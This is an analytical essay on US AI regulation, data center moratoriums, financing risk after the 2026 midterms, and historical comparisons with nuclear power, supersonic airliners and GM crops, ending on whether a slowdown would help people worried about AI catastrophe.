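The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes these steps as part of a series of defeats for the industry, whose trade group also failed to get a broad Connecticut AI law vetoed.

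In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI laws by implication. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, disputes the agency's power to do this. The industry's clearest success, described in the same article, came in May, when Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices. No court had yet ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The suits may have contributed to the change, but they weren't the only pressure on the legislature.

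In June the White House was also negotiating a package that would block state AI laws for three years in exchange for three federal measures, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The measures were the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (on AI imitations of people's voices and faces) and a national age-verification rule. A House draft from the same month had a similar three-year block, aimed at state laws on developing AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

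Neither has become law, and the House and Senate disagree about the child-safety half of the trade. The House passed its own package on June 29, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports. A Senate committee later advanced four rival proposals, some of which cover chatbots, and several senators called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

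In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would also have overridden state laws, but it included a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A frontier developer could easily lose more time under that bill than under the state laws it replaced.

The November elections made a broad override less likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred new state rules on developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive.

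Even the original version would have left most of the relevant rules in place. It kept states' protections for minors, their rules for companies that use AI, and laws that apply to everyone, which should include most injury and nuisance law. Copyright law is already federal, so overriding state law wouldn't change it, and Congress can't repeal the GDPR.

### Overriding data center bans

The federal government can speed up its own permits. Trump ordered agencies to do so in July 2025, in *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, and the Energy Department has offered some of its land for data centers. That December, the House voted 221 to 196 to pass the SPEED Act, which would shorten federal environmental reviews, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). The bill then stalled, according to Washington Examiner's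 *Permitting reform stalled in the Senate*, and will expire in early January unless the Senate passes it. Neither the order nor the bill requires counties to rezone land for data centers.

Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) points to a stronger precedent, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limited local governments' power to keep out cell towers. Congress could do the same for data centers. In *How Trump can fight data center bans*, Overcash (2026) argues that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoriums. A court would probably have to settle that, and a builder that broke ground before the ruling would be taking a risk. A new law would be safer for builders, but Congress would have to pass it, and most voters don't want a data center nearby.

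### The limits that are hardest to escape

| Rule | Does moving help? | Would overriding state AI laws help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ruling that training infringes copyright | Partly, but American sales stay at risk | No, copyright is federal |
| GDPR | No, unless the developer gives up European users | No |
| Product-safety suits | No, the law follows the users | Only if Congress also overrides ordinary injury law |
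| Child-protection rules | No, for the same reason | Perhaps, but new federal rules would probably replace them |
| Local or state data center limits | Yes, if another site has land and power | No, unless Congress also overrides zoning and state permits |

Data center limits are the easiest to escape while they are local, but the hardest once they are national. The other rules are difficult to escape by moving, but developers have less need to escape them because they can usually comply and keep training.

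The exception is an order that restricts how a company develops models. Florida has requested one that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the request among the states' efforts to act while bills stalled in Congress. Such an order would bind the company, so OpenAI couldn't avoid it by renting chips in Abu Dhabi, buying turbines or using better software. Unless it won an appeal, OpenAI would have to put the guardrails in place before it developed another model, and the delay would depend on how long that took. Rivals could continue developing theirs, though, so frontier development might not slow.

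### Whether smaller developers have the same options

Small developers can move more easily in one respect, because a company that rents a few thousand chips can switch to a cloud provider in another state or country within weeks if that provider has chips to spare. When chips are scarce, larger customers can outbid the small developer.

A start-up usually can't build or power its own site. According to the law firm White & Case, FERC's orders require large customers to make minimum payments toward the grid, backed by strict credit guarantees. Amazon can easily provide those guarantees, but a start-up may have to set aside money it needs for research.

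Small developers may also have few customers, and so little inference compute to move to research. If Anthropic had moved all of its 2025 inference spending to research, its research compute would have increased by 67%. Judging by the accounts described earlier, the same step would have given MiniMax 27% more and Z.ai only 5% more.

Of these options, software improvements are the most equally available to small and large developers. A small team can write better tools and instructions for a model that somebody else trained, and it can download a capable open model to build on. This could help the team compete for customers during a construction halt, but it wouldn't help much with training a frontier model, which still takes more chips than a small team can get.

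## Can regulation slow AI by frightening investors?

A developer that finds another site for its chips still has to pay for them, and much of that money comes from investors and lenders. If investors and lenders expect tougher rules, they may charge more or refuse to provide funding, even before a rule takes effect. Some commentators think this began in November 2026, when technology shares lost about $2 trillion two days after the midterm elections. Two weeks later, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record.

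### Why scaling depends on other people's money

The biggest cloud companies once paid for their data centers out of profits. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These plans total as much as $740 billion, 80% more than the four companies spent in 2025.

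Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The cash their businesses bring in no longer covers their capital spending, so they have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. In June Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported.

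The $3 trillion is Bloomberg's count of what those four companies and Oracle have promised to spend. It includes some unrelated items and leases of up to 30 years. A long lease protects construction from nervous investors for a while, because the cloud company must pay the rent even if its shares fall, and the landlord can borrow against the lease.

Developers depend even more on outside money. OpenAI's costs of $34 billion in 2025 were far above its revenue, and it plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue grows a great deal or investors cover the difference.

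The most exposed companies are specialist data center firms such as CoreWeave, which borrow to buy chips and rent them to AI developers. CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June.

### How legal risk makes money more expensive

Suppose a bank would charge 8% interest to lend $10 billion for a year to build a one-gigawatt data center with no permit problems. If the bank sees a 5% chance that a state freeze will stop the project and that it will recover only half the loan, it has to charge about 11% to expect the same return. The builder then pays an extra $300 million even if the freeze never comes. But the site costs about $50 billion including chips, so the extra interest adds less than 1% to the total cost.

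A refusal to lend would do more damage. Lenders commonly hold back a construction loan until the builder has its permits, so a freeze on permits can block the loan as well as the construction. A bank may also turn down a risky borrower rather than charge a very high interest rate, since the high rate itself makes default more likely.

Lawsuits can frighten investors in the same way, as the authors' suit might have done if Anthropic had not settled it.

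Borrowing costs can rise quickly. CoreWeave's bonds yielded 9.675% when it issued them in June and about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). CoreWeave still pays the original rate on those bonds, but new lenders would probably want close to 15%.

A rough calculation suggests that if data center owners borrowed at the October rate instead of the June rate, a developer that rented all its compute on a fixed budget would fall about seven weeks behind. If chips last five years and buildings twenty, a one-gigawatt site loses about $8.5 billion of its value each year. An owner that borrowed the full $50 billion would also pay $4.8 billion a year in interest at the June rate, or $7.5 billion at the October rate. To cover the difference, the owner would have to raise rents by about a fifth, so the developer would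 get a sixth less compute.

That is too high for the leaders, because most of their compute comes from companies like Microsoft and Google, which can borrow much more cheaply. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept expanding when chip rents rose earlier in the year.

### What happened in October and November

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 21 | Texas freezes environmental permits for data centers |
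| October 9 | Oregon extends its own freeze |
| October 12–16 | CoreWeave's shares fall by more than 25% |
| October 14 | The research firm Gartner forecasts that AI infrastructure will earn much less than it costs |
| October 26 | Anthropic publishes its share prospectus |
| November 3 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress, and voters restrict data centers in nearly every local ballot on them |
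| November 5 | The Nasdaq, an index heavy in technology shares, falls 5.5% |
| November 6 | Technology shares recover part of the loss |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares start trading, while the main US indexes reach seven-month lows |

On November 5, all three major indexes had their worst day since April 2025, according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026). Chipmakers fell the most. The last column combines the two days' changes.

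| | November 5 | November 6 | Both days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −4.4% | +0.3% | −4.1% |
| Nasdaq | −5.5% | +1.1% | −4.5% |
| Nvidia | −9% | +3% | −6% |
| AMD | −17% | +11% | −8% |
| Micron | −17% | +5% | −13% |

### Fear of regulation or doubt about revenue?

Most news reports blamed the elections for the fall. Nam (2026), in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout*, reported for NPR that investors feared Congress and the states would act against AI and data centers. President Trump blamed the Democrats. Dan Ives, an investment analyst who is optimistic about AI, agreed that fear of delays had caused the fall but thought investors had wildly overreacted.

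MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call this a "rewriting of history". They point out that AI shares were already falling in October, and attribute the fall to a growing belief that AI won't earn enough to justify its cost. Gartner expected the industry to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue over the same period.

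The October falls do show that investors had other worries. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) described one of the deepest crises of confidence yet in a construction boom that relies increasingly on borrowing. But CoreWeave's fall came in the same week as Gartner's forecast, whereas MacCarthy and Klaus put it in the following week. Reuters reported on October 15, the day after the forecast, that the shares had slumped "further", so the forecast probably didn't start the slide.

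By October, Texas had already frozen permits, and Oregon extended its freeze on the last trading day before CoreWeave's worst week. Investors had been asking about regulation since the summer, when they repeatedly questioned Anthropic's finance chief about a possible slowdown in data center construction, according to 杨's *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*, a Chinese summary of a CNBC report from August. A fall before the vote could therefore reflect some fear of regulation, and a fall after it could reflect doubts about revenue.

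The timing of the November crash also fits the regulation theory poorly. On Wednesday, November 4, CNBC and Bloomberg published stories about the data center votes, but the crash came on Thursday. Investors may have needed a day to work out what the results meant, or something else may have added to the selling.

Share prices also respond only to surprises. If investors had thought a Democratic sweep was 60% likely, prices before the vote would already have included 60% of its expected effect, and the fall afterwards would show only the other 40%. So the fall on November 5 could understate how much investors feared regulation, even if other worries caused part of it.

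Economists try to separate causes like these with an event study. They estimate how a share price would have moved that day without the news, usually from the movement of the whole market, and attribute the rest of its actual movement to the news. That works badly here because AI companies make up so much of the main indexes. Comparing companies that should respond differently to limits on construction would be more useful. Chipmakers would lose sales if fewer data centers were built, but owners of finished ones could charge higher rents. If investors had instead lost faith in AI revenue, shares in both groups should fall.

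The big losses at Nvidia, AMD and Micron fit both theories. CoreWeave's shares rebounded in the second week of November. This fits the regulation theory slightly better, since CoreWeave's existing data centers would be worth more if rivals couldn't build. But the company also reported earnings that week, which may be why its shares rose.

The two fears probably reinforced each other. A company that owes billions and needs new revenue to pay the interest may not survive a six-month permit delay that a company with little debt and reliable customers could. Investors who already doubted CoreWeave's finances in October therefore had more reason to worry about a freeze in November. The elections seem likely to have triggered much of the fall on November 5, but the dates alone can't establish how much of it would have happened without them.

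### What Anthropic told investors about the law

Anthropic's prospectus contains nearly 100 pages of risk factors, including government regulation, slowing revenue growth and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026). These lists are a poor guide to what a company expects, because securities law requires them and lawyers include almost every danger, since a company may be sued over an omission if its shares fall.

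The filing gives a good deal of attention to political retaliation. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes warnings that officials might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively or treat it worse in government contracts because of its views on AI safety. It also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, a dispute with the Pentagon, and the possible return of the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its best models for part of June. Most of this has little to do with present harms.

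Anthropic warned that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny. These companies supply its compute, and some have also financed it, so an antitrust order, unlike a privacy fine, could restrict both its chips and its funding.

SpaceX has given investors a more conventional warning about its AI products. The company says laws on privacy, content, youth protection and other matters could bring penalties, higher costs and fewer users, or force it to change its products. These are the effects such rules have had so far.

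### Where the money went afterwards

Anthropic's IPO suggests that investors were still willing to fund frontier AI. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17. That would have raised at most $74 billion, including every extra share the banks had an option to sell. A day later the company set the price at $83. It sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

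Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the IPO price, while worries about AI pushed the wider market down (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI's Sam Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He has an interest in saying so because OpenAI wants to sell its own shares next year, but Anthropic's share price supports his claim.

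Anthropic settled for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the roughly $2 trillion that investors had predicted in August. It therefore had to sell 5.4% of the company rather than 4.1% to raise $81.3 billion. This diluted existing shareholders more, but the company still raised the full amount. Regulation may not explain the lower valuation, since Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

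Anthropic now holds about $210 billion, including the $131 billion it already had. Even if it earned nothing from customers, it could pay for compute for five years at the third quarter's rate, or for about a year and a half if its spending kept quadrupling, so a few bad months in the markets wouldn't force it to cancel a training run.

Specialist data center firms have much less protection. If they can't borrow, they will build less, and developers that rent from them will have to look elsewhere. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thought Anthropic had more room for error than a smaller lab because it rents from many companies. But he distinguished its contracted capacity from the capacity that has power and permits.

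It is too early to say whether the fall changed spending plans. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, promised the day after the crash to keep expanding, but didn't say whether any company was reconsidering or delaying a project. The big cloud companies usually give investors their spending plans for the year in late January and February. Cuts announced then would be much better evidence than one day's share prices, although a company might cut spending because of weak sales or permit problems.

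### Could restrictions save developers from overbuilding?

MacCarthy and Klaus accept that the backlash will slow data center construction, but think the slowdown may help the industry. They compare the race between OpenAI and Anthropic to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Each company spends heavily on training because it fears that the other will get ahead. If neither can get enough new data centers, each has less reason to fear its rival's spending. Both could then train less and use more of their chips to serve customers, who bring in the revenue.

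MacCarthy and Klaus borrow part of the argument from the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who wrote that the backlash "might save them from themselves". If the industry can support 100 new data centers and companies plan 1,000, blocking the other 900 spares investors the losses on them. They also argue that existing models are good enough for almost all ordinary business uses. Spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model at the time, had leveled off at about 11% of the revenue from the company's tools.

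The Gartner figures overstate the case for a glut, because a data center finished in 2029 will earn most of its revenue after 2030. There was also little sign of a surplus in 2026. Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute in the third quarter, which it probably wouldn't have done if chips had been plentiful. A glut could still come in 2028, when much more capacity is due to open.

The prisoner's dilemma may also persist. When compute is scarce, a company that uses its chips for training gains an advantage that rivals can't easily match by buying more chips. Anthropic is unlikely to give up training in order to serve more customers, because its business plan depends on models that help build their successors. If scarcity raises the price of each training run, the leading companies may cut other spending instead.

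If MacCarthy and Klaus are right about the glut, restrictions would slow AI at first by slowing construction. But they could speed it up later by preventing a crash that would have bankrupted data center firms, frightened lenders and left developers short of money for years. A crash wouldn't necessarily hold back the strongest developers, though, because one with $200 billion in the bank could cheaply rent or buy bankrupt firms' chips and train on them.

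## Have rules against immediate harms ever halted another technology?

A construction boom can collapse while the technology still works. American utilities had canceled 100 nuclear reactors by the end of 1982, which made up 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983).

Nuclear power, supersonic airliners and genetically modified (GM) crops faced rules about pollution, noise or other everyday harms. A noise rule has kept supersonic airliners out of much of their potential market for half a century. In the United States, rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but weak demand for new power plants did at least as much to end the reactor-building boom. Europe's halt to GM approvals mostly affected where farmers grew the crops.

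### How American reactors became slow to build

Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff of its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), grew by about 50% while their caseload grew by about 600%, so the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Utilities were also ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when nobody had run one larger than about 200, which raised safety questions that took time to answer.

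The first big dispute over an everyday harm from nuclear power was about warm water. Plants returned cooling water to rivers and lakes 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which could harm fish. Utilities resisted building cooling towers until they found that lawsuits and delays cost them more than the towers would. They then met the demand, and by 1971 most new plants on inland waters included cooling systems.

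A new environmental law caused more trouble by requiring federal agencies, from January 1970, to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to take up most environmental issues at a licensing hearing only if somebody raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to consider the environment on its own initiative at every important stage.

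The Atomic Energy Commission rewrote its rules, affecting 88 reactors then in permitting, construction or licensing, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026). Licensing stopped for two years. Reactors completed under the new rules took more than two years longer to build than earlier ones and cost about 25% more, according to *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power.

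Those figures compare plants before and after the ruling, so they also reflect everything else that changed in those years. Construction also continued at most sites. Resources for the Future's *Calvert Cliffs*, written soon after the ruling, describes partial suspensions in only a few cases. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* (Davis, 2018) recounts that the AEC's list of reasons for rising costs in 1971 included late deliveries of components.

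Safety rules were changing too. The number of federal guides to acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and regulators often applied new requirements to half-built plants. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) describes the delays this caused on site. A crew at an ordinary power plant would move a pipe that got in the way of a beam, but the crew at California's Diablo Canyon had to document the conflict, send it to an engineer, wait for a new drawing and get it approved. That took days or weeks, and there were thousands of such changes. Sometimes crews had to tear out finished work.

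In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses for ten months and imposed hundreds of new requirements.

Delay raises costs for anyone who builds with borrowed money. If a utility borrows at 10% and spends evenly throughout construction, interest adds about 28% to the cost of a plant that takes five years and 67% to one that takes ten. American reactors completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s similar reactors routinely took 150 to 200.

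### How much of the cost came from regulation

The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, compiles construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. US reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. The costs exclude interest, so the increase reflects extra work and higher prices rather than the cost of financing a longer build.

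Lovering and her co-authors thought regulation contributed significantly, but they didn't calculate its share. They thought it was probably one of dozens of causes, including a lack of standard designs and the structure of the power industry. In their data, Florida's St. Lucie 2 largely escaped the problem. It was under construction during the accident and still opened after six years, at $3,100 per kilowatt, while the most expensive reactors of that period cost nearly $11,000.

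*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72% of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Regulation raised many of these costs, but so did poor planning and low morale, and the study doesn't divide the 72% among these causes.

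Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated regulation's share of the cost increase for one part of the plant, the containment building, which is an airtight shell around the reactor. The cost of building it more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety inspection and similar interference with work on site, and another 30% to research and design changes. The remaining 40% or so came from a general decline in how well crews and managers worked, with problems such as missing tools and materials.

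Regulation's true share is probably above 30%, because some of the design changes were also meant to improve safety. But IFP applies the 30% figure to the cost of whole plants, which the study doesn't support. The direct cost of the containment building was only 3–4% of the total in 1976 and 1987.

In *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler criticized Lovering's study for leaving out interest and relying on unaudited figures from South Korea's nuclear utility. They agreed that the Three Mile Island accident had raised costs, partly through new regulation, but objected to treating it as the main reason for the industry's decline, because 40% of American reactor cancellations came before it.

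The rules that followed the Three Mile Island accident were meant to prevent meltdowns, so they were closer to catastrophic-risk regulation than to limits on heating rivers. Costs rose far more after the accident than after the Calvert Cliffs ruling. The nuclear case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that regulating present harms can halt a technology.

### Why utilities canceled their orders

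The Energy Information Administration examined the reasons utilities gave for the 100 cancellations. Many utilities gave several reasons, so the rows overlap.

| Reason | Reactors affected |
| --- | --- |
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | About half |
| Trouble raising money | 44, including 5 for this reason alone |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37, none for this reason alone |
| Coal or another source had become cheaper | 18 |
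| A state refused to certify the plant | 6 |

Utilities had a motive to blame regulators rather than their own forecasts, yet they cited demand more often than regulation. The study concluded that regulation alone was not enough to stop a plant, but that it could make one more expensive than coal or too slow to meet demand. A utility with weak finances and slower sales growth then had good reason to cancel the plant, and it could usually do so without losing customers because most utilities had local monopolies.

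Utilities finished many of the plants they had already started, and American nuclear generation more than doubled between the accident and 1990. But no new American reactor came into service between 1996 and 2016. Other countries kept building. Pielke reports that Japanese reactors took about four years to build on average, and that reactors in a standard French series typically took 65 to 90 months. China generated no nuclear power until the early 1990s, and in 2025 it generated 62% as much as the United States.

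### Supersonic airliners

An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a boom. Booms brought thousands of complaints about noise and property damage, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Puts US Aviation Technology on Fast Track* (2025). In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land. The agency's reason, quoted in Scata's *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025), was that research into the effects of booms had been "inconclusive".

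The ban closed busy routes such as New York to Los Angeles, where a supersonic airliner could have saved business travelers hours. Airlines could still fly supersonic over the ocean, but Concorde, the British-French airliner, couldn't cross the Pacific nonstop, so the North Atlantic was its only large market. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France.

The rule limited speed rather than noise. Manufacturers could not have sold even a quiet supersonic airliner for flights across the United States, so they had little reason to design one. Utilities could comply with warm-water rules by building a cooling tower, but no change to Concorde's design would have made its supersonic flights there legal.

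Supersonic travel also had other problems. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, about three months before the ban took effect, though the FAA had proposed it in 1970 and the airlines could anticipate it. Concorde also burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet, and oil prices soared the following winter. The Soviet Union had plenty of land to fly over and didn't have to obey the FAA, yet its supersonic airliner carried passengers for only seven months. The ban probably ended any chance of a large market, but Concorde might well have failed without it.

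In June 2025, the White House's *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on overland supersonic flight within 180 days. The deadline passed that December, and the agency issued its proposal on July 2, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The proposal would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* explains that any boom reaching the ground would have to stay below 0.11 pounds per square foot of pressure. Concorde's boom was about 18 times as strong.

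A second rule will limit noise during takeoff, landing and supersonic cruising. FAA's *Supersonic Flight* gives mid-2027 as the target for finishing both rules. Even if the agency meets that target, airlines could still wait years for a supersonic airliner, because none is on sale today and a manufacturer would have to develop and certify one. A rule that lasts for decades can therefore continue to delay a technology after its repeal.

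### Genetically modified crops

The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in October 1998 without passing a law requiring it. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization in 2003, and a WTO panel found that a general moratorium had existed in practice, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. *EU Loses GM Foods Ruling*, published by FoodIngredientsFirst, reports that limited approvals resumed in May 2004.

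During Europe's halt, farmers elsewhere expanded their planting of GM crops from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, according to ISAAA, a group that promotes the crops. European farmers have grown few GM crops besides one type of insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. An American official quoted by FoodIngredientsFirst said the halt had also discouraged adoption in other parts of the world, so planting might have grown even faster without it.

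### What decided each case

| | American nuclear power | Supersonic airliners | GM crops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | Fell short of utilities' forecasts | Limited by high fares and fuel costs | Strong among farmers in the Americas, weak among European shoppers |
| Other places to build or operate | Abroad, but that didn't help American utilities | Mainly routes over the ocean | Farmland outside Europe |
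| Length of the restriction | Licensing pauses of two years and ten months, and a decade of changing rules | Since 1973 | More than five years |
| Did one rule block the whole product? | No, but every reactor needed a federal license | It blocked all flights over American land, whatever the design | It blocked new varieties, but only in Europe |
| Were rivals bound too? | Other American utilities were, but foreign ones weren't | Every civil airline was, when flying over the United States | Farmers outside Europe weren't |

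Demand seems to have mattered most. Utilities and airlines already had reasons to stop buying when the rules arrived, while farmers in the Americas wanted GM seed and kept planting it. Three cases are too few to establish a general pattern, especially because people remember technologies that failed better than those that complied with rules and survived.

### Where frontier AI resembles nuclear power

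A data center, like a reactor, is a large building that needs land, water, a grid connection and several permits, and it sits on a fixed site that neighbors who object can easily identify. Both industries also depend on outside money, which they have to commit years ahead based on forecasts. Anthropic's $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases would be a heavy burden if its customers needed much less computing than it expects, as half-built reactors were for utilities in the 1970s.

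Outright refusals had little effect on either nuclear power or data centers. States blocked only six of the 100 canceled reactors, and local bans had delayed about a tenth of the planned data center capacity in the places they covered. Opposition to nuclear power did more damage indirectly, through longer hearings and rules that changed during construction. Something similar could happen to data centers if states kept adding conditions to projects already under construction, as Texas briefly did in 2026.

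Buildings and power equipment account for about $10 billion of the $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data center. If that part became 2.8 times as expensive, as happened with reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, the total would rise by 36% to $68 billion. A developer with a fixed budget could then afford 26% less compute, which would set it back less than three months if its compute was quadrupling every year.

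The longer construction times would hurt much more. A build that now takes 12 to 18 months would take 2.2 times as long, or 26 to 40 months, so new capacity would arrive 14 to 22 months late. Builders could reduce the delay by starting earlier, but only if they could predict it. The nuclear case therefore suggests that long approvals would slow AI far more than expensive ones.

### Where the comparison breaks down

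A repeat of the nuclear experience looks unlikely, because most of a data center's cost is in chips. Koomey and colleagues contrast reactors, which crews build one at a time on site, with mass-produced technologies such as solar panels, whose costs have fallen quickly. Chips are mass-produced too, and a county inspector can't order a builder to redesign one. A data center also takes much less time to build than a reactor did, which leaves less time for interest to accumulate or for regulators to change the rules.

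Demand for AI is much stronger than demand for nuclear power was in the late 1970s. Developers couldn't buy enough compute in the spring of 2026, and they paid higher prices rather than build less. But nuclear demand had looked just as secure in 1967. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. If AI revenue fell well short of forecasts, a permit delay that companies would tolerate today could lead some of them to cancel projects.

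Even then, developers would have a stronger reason than utilities did to keep building. An electric utility with a local monopoly could cancel a reactor, buy a coal plant, and supply its customers with the same electricity. If OpenAI canceled its next model, many of its customers could switch to Anthropic or Google within days.

Geography matters less to AI than to electricity or air travel. A reactor in France can't light homes in Ohio, and an airline that serves Los Angeles has to land there. But a model trained in one state can serve customers in another, so frontier AI is more like GM crops in this respect, at least while developers can find other places to build.

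Restrictions on AI have been short so far. The Texas permit freeze lasted eight weeks, while reactor licensing paused for two years after Calvert Cliffs and the supersonic ban lasted more than fifty years. A two-year pause would matter more to AI than it did to nuclear power because AI models improve so quickly, but no state has imposed one that long on data centers.

No present-harm rule blocks frontier AI as completely as the speed limit blocked supersonic flight over land. American developers don't need government permission to train a model, and they can comply with most of the rules they face by paying someone, adding a safeguard or filtering some data. A court ruling that all unlicensed training infringes copyright would affect every American developer, but they could still buy licenses. A national moratorium on data center construction would be closer to the supersonic ban, since no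 design would satisfy it, but developers could still train models on the chips they already had.

To halt frontier development, a rule would also have to bind foreign rivals. The FAA's ban applied to British and French airlines once they crossed the American coast, so no competitor could take over the routes it closed. Even an American rule that stopped all five leading developers would leave Chinese ones free to continue, and the delay to the frontier would last only until one of them reached the level the Americans would have reached. That could take longer than the current gap suggests, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to study.

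## Would a slowdown of this kind serve people trying to prevent catastrophe?

Even if no foreign rival can cancel out a delay, it helps people who fear a catastrophe only if it makes one less likely. Rules against present harms have delayed frontier development by a few days or weeks, if at all, and few of them require anyone to make a model safer. Direct limits on AI research could delay development much longer, though the limits companies adopted voluntarily in 2026 delayed it very little. People worried about extinction might still join campaigns against present harms in the hope of winning support for stronger rules later.

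### The case for joining

Until about 2022, few of the people most worried about AI wanted to try slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that they had dismissed the idea too quickly. Many of them had spent 15 years trying to design a superintelligence that would be perfectly good, yet they thought it absurdly ambitious to ask people not to build a dangerous one. She also thought they overestimated how hard it is to hold back a valuable technology. For example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

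Grace pointed out that holding back AI doesn't require a global treaty, because people in different places who share a worry can pass similar rules without consulting each other. Her essay wasn't about power bills or copyright, but the American moratoriums on data centers, more than 300 by October 2026, have spread in roughly this way.

In 2023 a campaigner in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risk, drafted a plan to fund lawsuits by artists and writers against AI companies. New AI laws might take a year or two to pass, but creators could sue immediately under existing laws. Lobbyists can also weaken a bill, but a company facing a lawsuit can only try to win it. The plan was meant as a model for later suits over working conditions, unsafe products and pollution.

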